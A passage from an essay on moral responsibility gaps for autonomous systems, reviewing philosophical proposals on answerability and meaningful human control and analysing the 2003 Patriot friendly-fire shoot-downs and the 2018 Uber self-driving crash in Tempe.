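Kiener thinks that people can take on these duties at will, much as they can make promises. If you promise to help a friend move house, you create an obligation and give your friend control over it, since he can release you. Similarly, one of the pump's engineers could tell the patient's family that she will answer for what happened. She would then owe them an explanation and an apology, and they could insist on these or release her. She can make this commitment before or after the accident. But she must have been involved in developing or using the pump, because an offer from a stranger would be meaningless and perhaps insulting.

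Kiener (2025) has since written a book that combines this power with "strict moral answerability". Like strict liability, it does not depend on fault, but it requires only that a person answer to others, not that they accept blame or punishment.

Kiener defends the engineer's offer against the objection that anyone who can give the family the explanation they badly need should do so, whether or not she has volunteered. He replies that people cannot create an obligation just by wanting someone to have it. A man may want his neighbour to be obliged to paint his house, but that does not oblige the neighbour to paint it. Kiener also argues that an apology from someone who is not responsible only expresses regret. His most practical point is that many people may be able to help the family, and a volunteer gives them a particular person to turn to, whereas without one each engineer may assume that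 a colleague has called.

Kiener accepts that his proposal may only narrow the gap in answerability, since nobody has to volunteer. He suggests that some jobs could require people to be answerable. This is easier to justify than making people accept blame in advance, because a duty to explain is a much lighter burden than punishment.

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) argues that computing professionals have such duties even if they never volunteer for them. In Goetze's example, a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. We expect the child's parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up, even though they did not pour the gravy and may have brought the child up well. If they only scolded the child, as someone at the next table might, they would have misunderstood what it means to be a parent.

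Goetze attributes such duties to what he calls moral entanglement. A person is morally entangled with another being, or with a machine, when it is unclear where her own agency ends and the other's behaviour begins. The parents are entangled with the child who poured the gravy because they shaped that child. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams thought something would be wrong with the driver if he felt no worse about it than a passer-by did.

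The engineers are entangled with the pump because they chose the software's training data, set its objective, and decided when it had learned enough. Those choices affect everything the pump does, including what no engineer foresaw. Goetze adds that computing professionals are usually best placed to anticipate and correct a system's faults. After an accident, they should therefore explain what happened, apologise, try to compensate the victims, and change both the system and the way they build such systems. If they make weapons, they might have to give up their military contracts.

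Goetze prefers this account to a professional code of conduct. A code can impose duties on programmers, but it does not explain why those duties should be theirs. Enforcement is also weak, since a computing association can expel a member but cannot stop her from working.

The account has its own weakness. According to Goetze, an entanglement is stronger, and creates stricter duties, when the connection is more important to a person's identity. An engineer whose work is central to her identity would then owe the patient more than a colleague who does it for the money, even if they wrote the software together. The patient could reasonably reject this. The duty seems better founded on the choices the engineers made, which are the same however they feel about their jobs.

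### Meaningful human control as a design standard

An engineer who promises to explain a machine's behaviour may be unable to do so if nobody understands the machine. Designers therefore have to prepare for these duties before anything goes wrong. Campaigners and diplomats concerned about autonomous weapons adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" for what they wanted to preserve, but engineers could not tell from the phrase what to build. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned it into a standard with two conditions. They think having a human present is not enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little.

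Their *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. They illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. It had learned to recognise snow. To track wolves, a program must satisfy two conditions, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge:

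- If the animal were a wolf, the program would classify it as a wolf, whatever the background.
- If the animal were not a wolf, the program would not classify it as one, whatever the background.

The hypothetical pump fails in the same way as the program. Suppose that, of every 100 restless patients in its training records, 98 were in pain and two were short of oxygen. Software that treated all restlessness as pain would be right 98 percent of the time, but it would be wrong about every patient whose breathing was failing, and more morphine is most dangerous for those patients.

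To meet the tracking condition, a developer must first decide whose reasons the system should follow. These need not be the user's. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws even if its owner interprets them differently. The pump should follow the doctor's reasons, which are to relieve pain without stopping the patient's breathing. The developer must then test the pump on patients for whom its usual signals are misleading, and decide how reliable it has to be.

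She can also restrict where the system operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it has its own lane. Similarly, the hospital could use the pump only for patients with healthy lungs.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon fails the condition.

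Unlike tracing blame, tracing in this sense requires neither harm nor an earlier faulty choice, and an inspector can check it before the system enters service. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that it is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent accidents, as well as to help people find a culprit afterwards.

Naming someone on a form does not satisfy this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether it could comply with the laws of war in that place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could take over its software. She could be ordered to consider all this and still be unable to do it.

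The pump's developer would therefore have to tell the hospital when the doses are likely to be wrong, help train the doctor in charge, and find out whether real doctors understand the training. She would also have to let the hospital inspect the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check, before using a machine, whether it will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot should check an aircraft before take-off. Designers must not make that check unreasonably difficult.

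*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the standard as a way to avoid situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Meeting the standard can ensure that someone can answer for a system, but it cannot ensure that someone is to blame. The careful developer could meet both conditions and do nothing wrong, and her pumps would still injure some patients. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may also have meaningful control over it, and he is clearly to blame.

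### Does it matter that no one is to blame?

Suppose the family receives an honest explanation, an apology, money for the patient's care, and evidence that the hospital has made the pumps safer. The only thing missing is someone who deserves blame. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) doubts that this is a problem.

He first considers the worry that engineers and commanders will become careless if no one can fairly blame them, punish them or make them pay. He replies that a gap can occur only when nobody was careless or malicious, so it gives careless people no excuse.

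This is convincing as an account of what people deserve, but incentives depend on what people expect to happen to them. If outsiders cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, the careless company may escape blame by claiming that no one could have foreseen the accident. A duty to explain reduces this danger because the company must show the victims what it tested and what it knew, which can reveal fault that would otherwise stay hidden.

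Others think a society owes victims someone to blame, and Sparrow considers this a matter of respect. Königs answers that saving even one life matters more than expressing respect, and that an army could show respect in other ways, such as building a monument or observing a minute's silence. He adds that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, which people can change.

A monument would be a poor substitute, because the relatives would still not know why the weapon fired. Sparrow says respect requires that "someone should accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible". A defence minister who accepts responsibility, meets the relatives and answers their questions would do better than a monument, and seems to satisfy the first part of this requirement even if she was not at fault.

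Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that victims and society want wrongdoers condemned, and that public blame can compensate victims symbolically. But they describe this as a wish to see someone condemned if that person acted wrongly without justification or excuse. When no one did, condemning someone would satisfy the victims only as long as they falsely believed that person was culpable. The anger behind what Danaher calls the retribution gap may be understandable, but it does not oblige an innocent person to take the blame.

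Danaher himself has since argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that we should welcome some gaps. Suppose a doctor has the time and equipment to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Whichever she chooses, she fails someone she had a duty to help, and having good reasons does not remove her regret. She can tell herself that there was no real conflict, make the choice and live with it, or hand it to someone else. Handing it to another person only moves the burden, as happens when Facebook pays moderators to look at traumatic posts so that its users don't have to. A machine could make the choice without distress, but this brings relief only if people do not then insist that a human take responsibility for it.

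Danaher applies this only to tragic choices and reliable machines, and he warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions. His argument does not cover the pump, because no one had to choose between patients and the machine gave the wrong dose. Even in the doctor's case, someone decided to use the machine. Danaher discusses the philosopher Di Nucci's view that people who delegate a choice remain fully responsible for the outcome. A compromise seems possible in which the hospital answers for adopting the system and explains how it works, but no one has to bear the guilt for each patient it passes over.

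*Find the Gap* (Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, 2024) argues that the real trouble is that a machine is not vulnerable to the people it harms in the way that they are vulnerable to it. Gaps in knowledge and control are not the important difference, since people have them too. A nurse who injures a patient may have to face his anger and may need his forgiveness, and this can change how she treats the next patient. A pump that injures him needs nothing from him, and better predictions of its behaviour would not change this.

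If Vallor and Vierkant are right, it matters how someone takes responsibility as well as whether anyone does. An engineer who sits down with the family is vulnerable to their anger in a way the machine cannot be, and she may come away determined to build a better pump. A letter from the company's lawyers might contain the same facts without making anyone vulnerable to the family.

### Choosing who answers

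These proposals can also go wrong if a hospital that needs someone to answer for its pumps chooses a person who finds it hard to refuse. Suppose a manager asks a junior nurse to sign a form accepting responsibility for every dose on her ward, and she signs because she needs the job. The form would fail all of Champagne and Tonkens's conditions, since the nurse is not senior, may know little about the software and did not agree freely. Under their rule about coercion, the manager would be responsible if he forced her to sign. But unless someone enforces that rule, the family will see only the nurse's name. Danaher recalls Madeleine Elish's warning about "moral crumple zones", in which users take the blame for systems they had no say in designing.

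Some of the proposals could make this easier. Kiener thinks that taking responsibility is more valuable when a person was close to the harm and when her contribution was important. The nurse was closer to the harm than the engineers, although they contributed more to it. The tracing condition requires understanding but does not explicitly require power. If the hospital trained the nurse well and told her that families would hold her to account, she might meet the condition as worded even if she could not change anything about the pump. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* more usefully suggests looking first to people who had control beforehand and expected to benefit personally, which would usually lead to the manufacturer or the hospital's managers.

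Someone who is to answer for the accident also needs access to the pump's records to explain it, money to compensate the patient, and authority to take the other pumps off the wards. Legislators who name an answerable party in advance can choose one that has them. The nurse has none of these powers. She can tell the family she is sorry, and they may direct their anger at her while the people who could fix the pump never have to meet them.

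## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Both times, soldiers were supervising a machine that other people had designed, set up and taught them to trust. Investigators reconstructed the losses in some detail, which makes it possible to examine what the people involved controlled and knew.

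Much of the evidence is still secret. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, released only a summary of its report, and the full reports of the Army's boards of inquiry are classified. Patriot followed rules that programmers had written, so these cases cannot be used to test Matthias's claim about machines that learn. They are relevant to his doubt that people can supervise machines that act very fast.

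### Automatic and semi-automatic modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station, where a small crew watches the radar display. A computer classifies each object the radar detects as an aircraft or a type of missile, largely by how it flies. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes a battery's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps the crew assess a target, but an operator must authorise firing. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, an operator can still abort the interceptor in flight. The main difference is what happens when the operator does nothing. An inattentive operator may let an enemy missile through in semi-automatic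 mode, or let the system kill a friendly pilot in automatic mode.

Automatic mode is a form of supervisory control, in which the machine acts and a human watches and steps in when needed. Hawley objects that Patriot gave the human few opportunities to step in. Its designers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misidentify something. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it therefore told units not to use automatic mode.

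This policy changed because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of an interception. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Hawley recalls that the Army came home very pleased with Patriot and began to rely on automatic mode.

### Tornado ZG710

On the night of 22 March 2003, Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what an RAF board of inquiry found. Before take-off, ground crew had checked the aircraft's IFF ("identification friend or foe") equipment, which replies automatically to signals from friendly radar stations. They tested only Mode 4, an encrypted signal, and it worked.

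As the Tornado neared its base, the pilot began to descend. Patriot's computer contained criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar stations. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available around the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The crew's screen displayed a symbol for a missile coming straight at them.

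The battery sent a Mode 4 signal and received no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler signal, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of which aircraft were nearby.

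The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They fired, and the missile killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army, says the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide. This matters for blame because it left them almost no time to reconsider, while a minute would have allowed some. Even a minute was probably too short to get help. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, judges that the radio relay was too slow for the crew to ask headquarters about the target.

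The RAF board listed eight contributory factors:

- Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the known threat from Iraq.
- The rules of engagement did not stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.
- Firing doctrine and training encouraged crews to fire early and did not teach them to recognise false alarms.
- The battery was operating without direct links to headquarters. The board called this "autonomous" operation, but it meant that the battery was isolated, not that the machine acted on its own.
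- The battery had no Mode 1 codes.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- Planners had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account when they set the aircraft's routes.
- The instructions for flying without a working IFF were misleading.

On 14 May 2004, the day the British published this list, American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, had found no negligence by the Patriot crew. It also reported that no one had been charged or disciplined.

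The two findings are compatible. The RAF board also said that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and none of its eight factors is a careless act by the soldiers who fired. But this does not clear the people who wrote the rules, chose the criteria or allowed the battery to operate without its communications equipment. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame", which leaves open whether any person was to blame.

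The British coroner Andrew Walker was more critical. He called the deaths "entirely avoidable", criticised the decision to put the battery so close to a busy flight path, and found that its crew had inadequate training (BBC News, *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'*, 2006). The RAF board had described the same crew as "fully trained". Both could be right if the soldiers had met the Army's standard and the standard was too low. The Army's own board of inquiry thought it was too low, and Hawley quotes its conclusion that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

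McCarthy traces some of these failures to the battalion headquarters. It let the battery operate with Mode 4 as its only way of recognising a friendly aircraft. It also did not send narrower missile criteria by voice, which the crew could have entered by hand. McCarthy could not tell whether anyone there had considered the danger to friendly aircraft, which we would need to know to decide how much blame they deserve. The thesis uses a method designed to explain accidents without assigning blame. The method may help engineers prevent the next accident, but it cannot show that nobody was to blame.

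### An order to get ready

In his last e-mail home, Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot, listed avoiding Patriot missiles among his main concerns (UPI, 2003). On 2 April, 11 days after the loss of the Tornado, he was flying his F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala in central Iraq.

By then, according to Hawley, commanders had told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby to prevent another mistake. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which was supposed to give officers time for a second look.

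That day, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so his order removed the last obstacle to firing and the system launched automatically. Hawley says the director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. The interceptor, which used its own seeker to find a target at close range, hit White's aircraft and killed him.

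Central Command's summary gives a somewhat different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile. Because their reports agreed, the operators became more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But in a passage of the summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery to "launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version.

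The difference affects what the director can be blamed for. If he ordered a launch, he chose to fire at what he thought was an enemy missile, but if he only ordered the launchers readied, he did not choose to fire. Either way, he believed a missile was coming, and the agreement between the batteries gave him some reason to believe it. That agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed if the same fault could mislead both batteries.

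An Army board of inquiry recommended that he receive a reprimand from a general for not stopping the interceptor in flight. *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (Stearns, 2008), from a later lawsuit, quotes a list of alleged Army errors from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer. The list drew partly on a letter from a US naval commander. It alleges that the director did not call up further data on the target before firing, and that he and others at the command post failed to notice that the target was taking evasive action. Until impact, they could have ordered the interceptor to destroy itself. Meanwhile, an AWACS radar aircraft was correctly tracking White as friendly, but the military had not integrated Patriot with it. Raytheon had an obvious interest in blaming the Army. It also suggested that White might not have switched on his IFF.

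Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. This is a good defence of the failure to stop the interceptor, because a crew with a few seconds can easily miss clues that seem obvious to a board with months to study them. It is a weaker defence of the order itself, since a tactical director should know which mode his batteries are in. But the commanders share that fault, because anyone could cancel their safeguard with an order that sounded routine.

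Central Command's spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted" and that there were no plans to punish the personnel involved. A reprimand in the US Army can be an administrative measure, so her statement does not rule one out, but Hawley does not say that anyone issued one. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

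### Why the crews trusted the system

Patriot had done well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that it engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. It hit at least eight and probably all nine, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

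American Patriot units therefore engaged 11 targets, nine of them missiles and two of them friendly aircraft. The share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft was

2 / (9 + 2) ≈ 18 percent.

Yet Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on only 2 of 41,000 sorties, or about 0.005 percent. By that measure it looks very safe, although it looks dangerous when judged by the share of its engagements that hit friendly aircraft. That share is more relevant to a crew deciding whether to fire, because it shows how often the supposed enemy was a friend. If Iraq had fired 500 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, only 0.4 percent of its engagements would have hit friendly aircraft, and a crew that trusted the computer would almost always have been right.

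The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion without this calculation. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The risk of misidentification was even greater for targets classified as anti-radiation missiles, and the only target that an American Patriot engaged under that classification during the war was the Tornado.

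The board estimated that the 60 Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could lead to a shoot-down. As with the hospital pumps, the people responsible for the whole operation could foresee the danger better than a crew watching one screen.

Research on supervisory control suggests that it was unreasonable to rely on the crews to catch the mistakes. Hawley reviewed the evidence and concluded that people find it very hard to stay alert for long when nothing unusual happens. The general who asked Hawley to study the shoot-downs described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When a machine works well for a long time, its supervisors stop making checks they would otherwise make, which researchers call automation complacency. They also lose track of what is going on, so they are slower to notice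 a problem and take over.

Similar problems have occurred in other fields. According to Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), operators of the Therac-25 radiation machine restarted it after error messages dozens or hundreds of times a day, until their confirmation became meaningless. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, cites studies in which drivers who trusted their car's automation ignored warnings and reacted more slowly in emergencies. It also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice disrupted the speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the trained pilots made choices that stalled the aircraft. Numerous alarms made it very hard for them to recognise what was happening.

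This evidence comes largely from accidents, so we cannot use it to estimate how often supervisors fail. Better training and procedures can also improve a crew's supervision. CSET compares Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's similar missile defence system, and concludes that an organisation's training and doctrine can lead its operators to trust a machine too much. An organisation can prevent this, but accidents remain possible. In December 2024, the Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that many problems contributed, some of them systemic.

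The research shifts some of the blame from the crews to the people who relied on them. If almost anyone would lose concentration in that job, a soldier who does so has a partial excuse, but a planner who knows or should know this cannot count the soldier as an adequate safeguard. American military rules required "positive human control" over such weapons, but Hawley says nobody clearly defined the phrase and officials were satisfied with little more than having someone at the controls. He concludes that an automated system run by an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

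### What the Army had been told

Hawley had warned about this in 1992, in a paper that applied existing research on automation to air defence. He wrote it because he was concerned that the Army planned to keep using automatic mode after the Gulf War. He also spoke to the people who developed Patriot and its training, but he says he "got nowhere". After the 2003 losses, he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and one of the investigators then told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

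The Army had more specific evidence than Hawley's warning, which came from a paper about automation in general and could not have predicted a false track over Karbala. Hawley may not be the most impartial judge of that warning, but his 2007 report also describes a series of operational tests in which Patriot misclassified targets. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach the crews' training. The developers assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, and nobody tested that assumption.

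After the Gulf War, the Army had also reduced training and put less experienced soldiers in its crews. Instructors had them practise fixed drills and spent too little time on situations where the computer might be wrong. Hawley traces the mistakes of 2003 to decisions that system designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had travelled with a Patriot battery during the war, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no way other than Mode 4 to identify friendly aircraft.

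*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that studies of military accidents pay too little attention to how armed forces buy software. Contractors often write the software with little input from the soldiers who will use it, and a design decision may contribute to an accident decades later. For example, Patriot's designers took its automatic mode from a system for nuclear war, and the mode was still in use in 2003 in a sky full of coalition aircraft.

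### Who could be to blame

The table summarises what each party controlled, what it knew and what happened to it afterwards.

| | What they controlled | What they knew | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew that shot down the Tornado | Whether to fire | The screen showed a missile, and there was no IFF reply | No charges or discipline |
| Tactical director in the F/A-18 case | Whether to ready the launchers and whether to stop the interceptor | Two batteries had reported a missile; he did not know or forgot that "ready" would mean firing | An Army board recommended a reprimand; Central Command said no discipline was warranted |
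| Commanders | Operating mode, location of batteries, and whether to operate without communications equipment and codes | IFF had performed poorly in exercises; after 22 March, Patriot had already shot down a friendly aircraft | No reported punishment |
| Trainers | What crews practised | Tests had revealed misclassification, but trainers may not have been told | No reported punishment |
| Software designers | Missile criteria, displays and automatic mode | Tests had revealed misclassification | A court dismissed a lawsuit against Raytheon |
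| The Army | Training standards, staffing and whether to use Patriot despite its faults | Test results, reports of near misses in 1991, and Hawley's warning | Lost the authority to fire Patriot without Air Force approval |

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado have the best excuse. They could have held their fire, so they had some control. But the computer identified the aircraft as a missile, the aircraft did not identify itself, and the Army had taught them to trust the system without telling them about its known errors. They did not know that they were firing at a friendly aircraft, and it is hard to say that they should have known.

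Tracing seems the right reply for the people who made the earlier decisions. If developers or officers knew about the test results and did not pass them on to the crews, they met both conditions for blame, because they could have warned the crews and they knew what kind of accident might happen. Some of these people were probably negligent, but we cannot tell which ones, because the public reports do not name them or reveal exactly what each of them knew.

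They might reply that the risk was justified. Iraqi missiles might have carried chemical warheads, and Patriot stopped them from killing anyone. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask first, so Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, there were no more missiles to shoot down.

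That is a good reason not to switch Patriot off, but it does not justify neglecting precautions. The Army could have taught crews about false alarms, narrowed the missile criteria to the threats it expected from Iraq and loaded the Mode 1 codes without giving up its defence against ballistic missiles. The people responsible for Patriot did not take these precautions, so by Simpson and Müller's standard it was not a carefully made weapon that occasionally failed within tolerable limits.

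The commanders' position was harder to defend after 22 March, because they knew that Patriot had shot down a friendly aircraft. They responded by putting the launchers on standby, which was a sensible idea. But if they didn't make sure that every tactical director understood what "ready" would do in automatic mode, they carried it out carelessly. Reprimanding only the director would have treated him as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

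The blame that individuals deserve may still fall short of what three deaths seem to call for. Some of the people Hawley warned in 1992 had probably changed jobs by 2003, and those who designed the automatic mode did not decide how the Army would train its crews. An engineer may have reported a misclassification and reasonably expected the trainers to deal with it, but the trainers may never have heard about it. Each of these people may deserve little or no blame, which would leave a responsibility deficit.

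Here it helps to treat the Army as a group agent that can itself be to blame. It received the warnings and test results over many years and had the power to connect them, even if no single officer knew about all of them. Hawley describes a weakness he saw in its procedures during a later test of Patriot software. When a test revealed a hardware fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan to fix it, but when it revealed a training fault, the official evaluators thought they had no authority to demand a plan from the commands in charge of training. A serious problem could therefore remain even if every office followed its own rules.

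The two shoot-downs look more like a failure to hold people to account, probably combined with a responsibility deficit, than a responsibility gap in the strict sense. The lawsuit over White's death supports this. His widow, Akiko White, sued Raytheon, arguing that the company knew Patriot often mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. Raytheon replied that the Army had known about Patriot's limits and decided to use it anyway. They disagreed about who had accepted the danger, but by either account someone knew about it before White died.

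No court decided which of them was right. The Secretary of the Army declared that the case would require evidence about Patriot's weaknesses and rules of engagement that had to remain secret. Judge Stearns accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but he dismissed the lawsuit, without deciding who was at fault, because Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing state secrets.

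White's family did not get a full explanation either. Central Command took 20 months to release its summary, which did not explain why the operators had mistaken an aircraft for a missile. Even if everyone involved had been blameless, the military could still have owed the family an answer. It may have had good reason to withhold technical details, but without them outsiders could not tell an innocent mistake from negligence.

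The Army did add more oversight of firing decisions, teach crews to question the computer and include situations like those of 2003 in their training. But when it tested new Patriot software in 2006, Hawley's team again saw crews shoot down friendly aircraft far too often. The team also came under great pressure to support the software's release on the promise of later fixes, and the official request for release mostly left out the problems with training. Anyone who approved the release after reading the test results could not have claimed ignorance if another pilot had died.

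## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, who was supervising the car for Uber, had broken one of the company's clearest rules by streaming a television show on her phone while the car drove itself. In this she differed from the soldiers who shot down the Tornado in 2003, who had done what the Army taught them.

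The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's sensor data and video of the road and of Vasquez. It published a detailed account, so outsiders know much more about who did what than in the Patriot cases.

### The last six seconds

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. She was about 107 metres away and had started to cross from the median towards the car's lane.

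To predict where an object would go, the software classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or something unknown, then combined its previous positions with the usual goal of that type of object. The usual goal of a vehicle, for instance, is to continue along its lane. But each time the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the previous positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary.

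| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
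| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. Her successive positions would have shown this, but the software kept discarding them. As a result, it sometimes predicted that she would stay where she was and sometimes that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or cyclist might.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber had not programmed it to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. To predict that she would cross, it would have had to rely on her observed movement and keep classifying her as a pedestrian.

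At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, it placed her fully in the car's path, could no longer steer around her, and recognised an emergency. It then waited one second without braking. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked whether the danger was real and the operator had a chance to take over, but no alarm alerted the operator to do so.

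When the second was up, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within the braking limits that Uber had set. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if doing so would only make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. Vasquez had looked up about a second before the impact, and she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

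### Whether the car could have stopped

The following estimate is the author's own, not the NTSB's, and it is idealised. It assumes a flat road and software that starts braking the moment it predicts a collision. At 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, the car was travelling at 44.6 mph, or 19.9 metres per second. At a constant speed, the distance left was

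19.9 × 2.6 ≈ 52 m.

Uber's software could slow the car by at most 7 m/s², and it could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s³. It would therefore have taken 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. In that time the car would have travelled

19.9 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6 ≈ 25.6 m

and slowed to about 15 metres per second. Stopping from that speed at 7 m/s² takes another

15² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16.1 m,

which makes about 42 metres in all. The car really had slightly less than 52 metres, because it was already slowing for a planned right turn. The recorded speeds give 48 to 50 metres, which was still enough. At that moment the brakes could have saved Herzberg, even within Uber's limits, if the software had predicted that she would walk into the car's lane.

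By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop within those limits. By the same method, braking at once instead of waiting would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35. The one-second delay therefore mattered less than the late prediction and the rule that made braking build up so slowly.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber designed its system to switch them off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated what they would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of the 20 variations the car missed her, because braking gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

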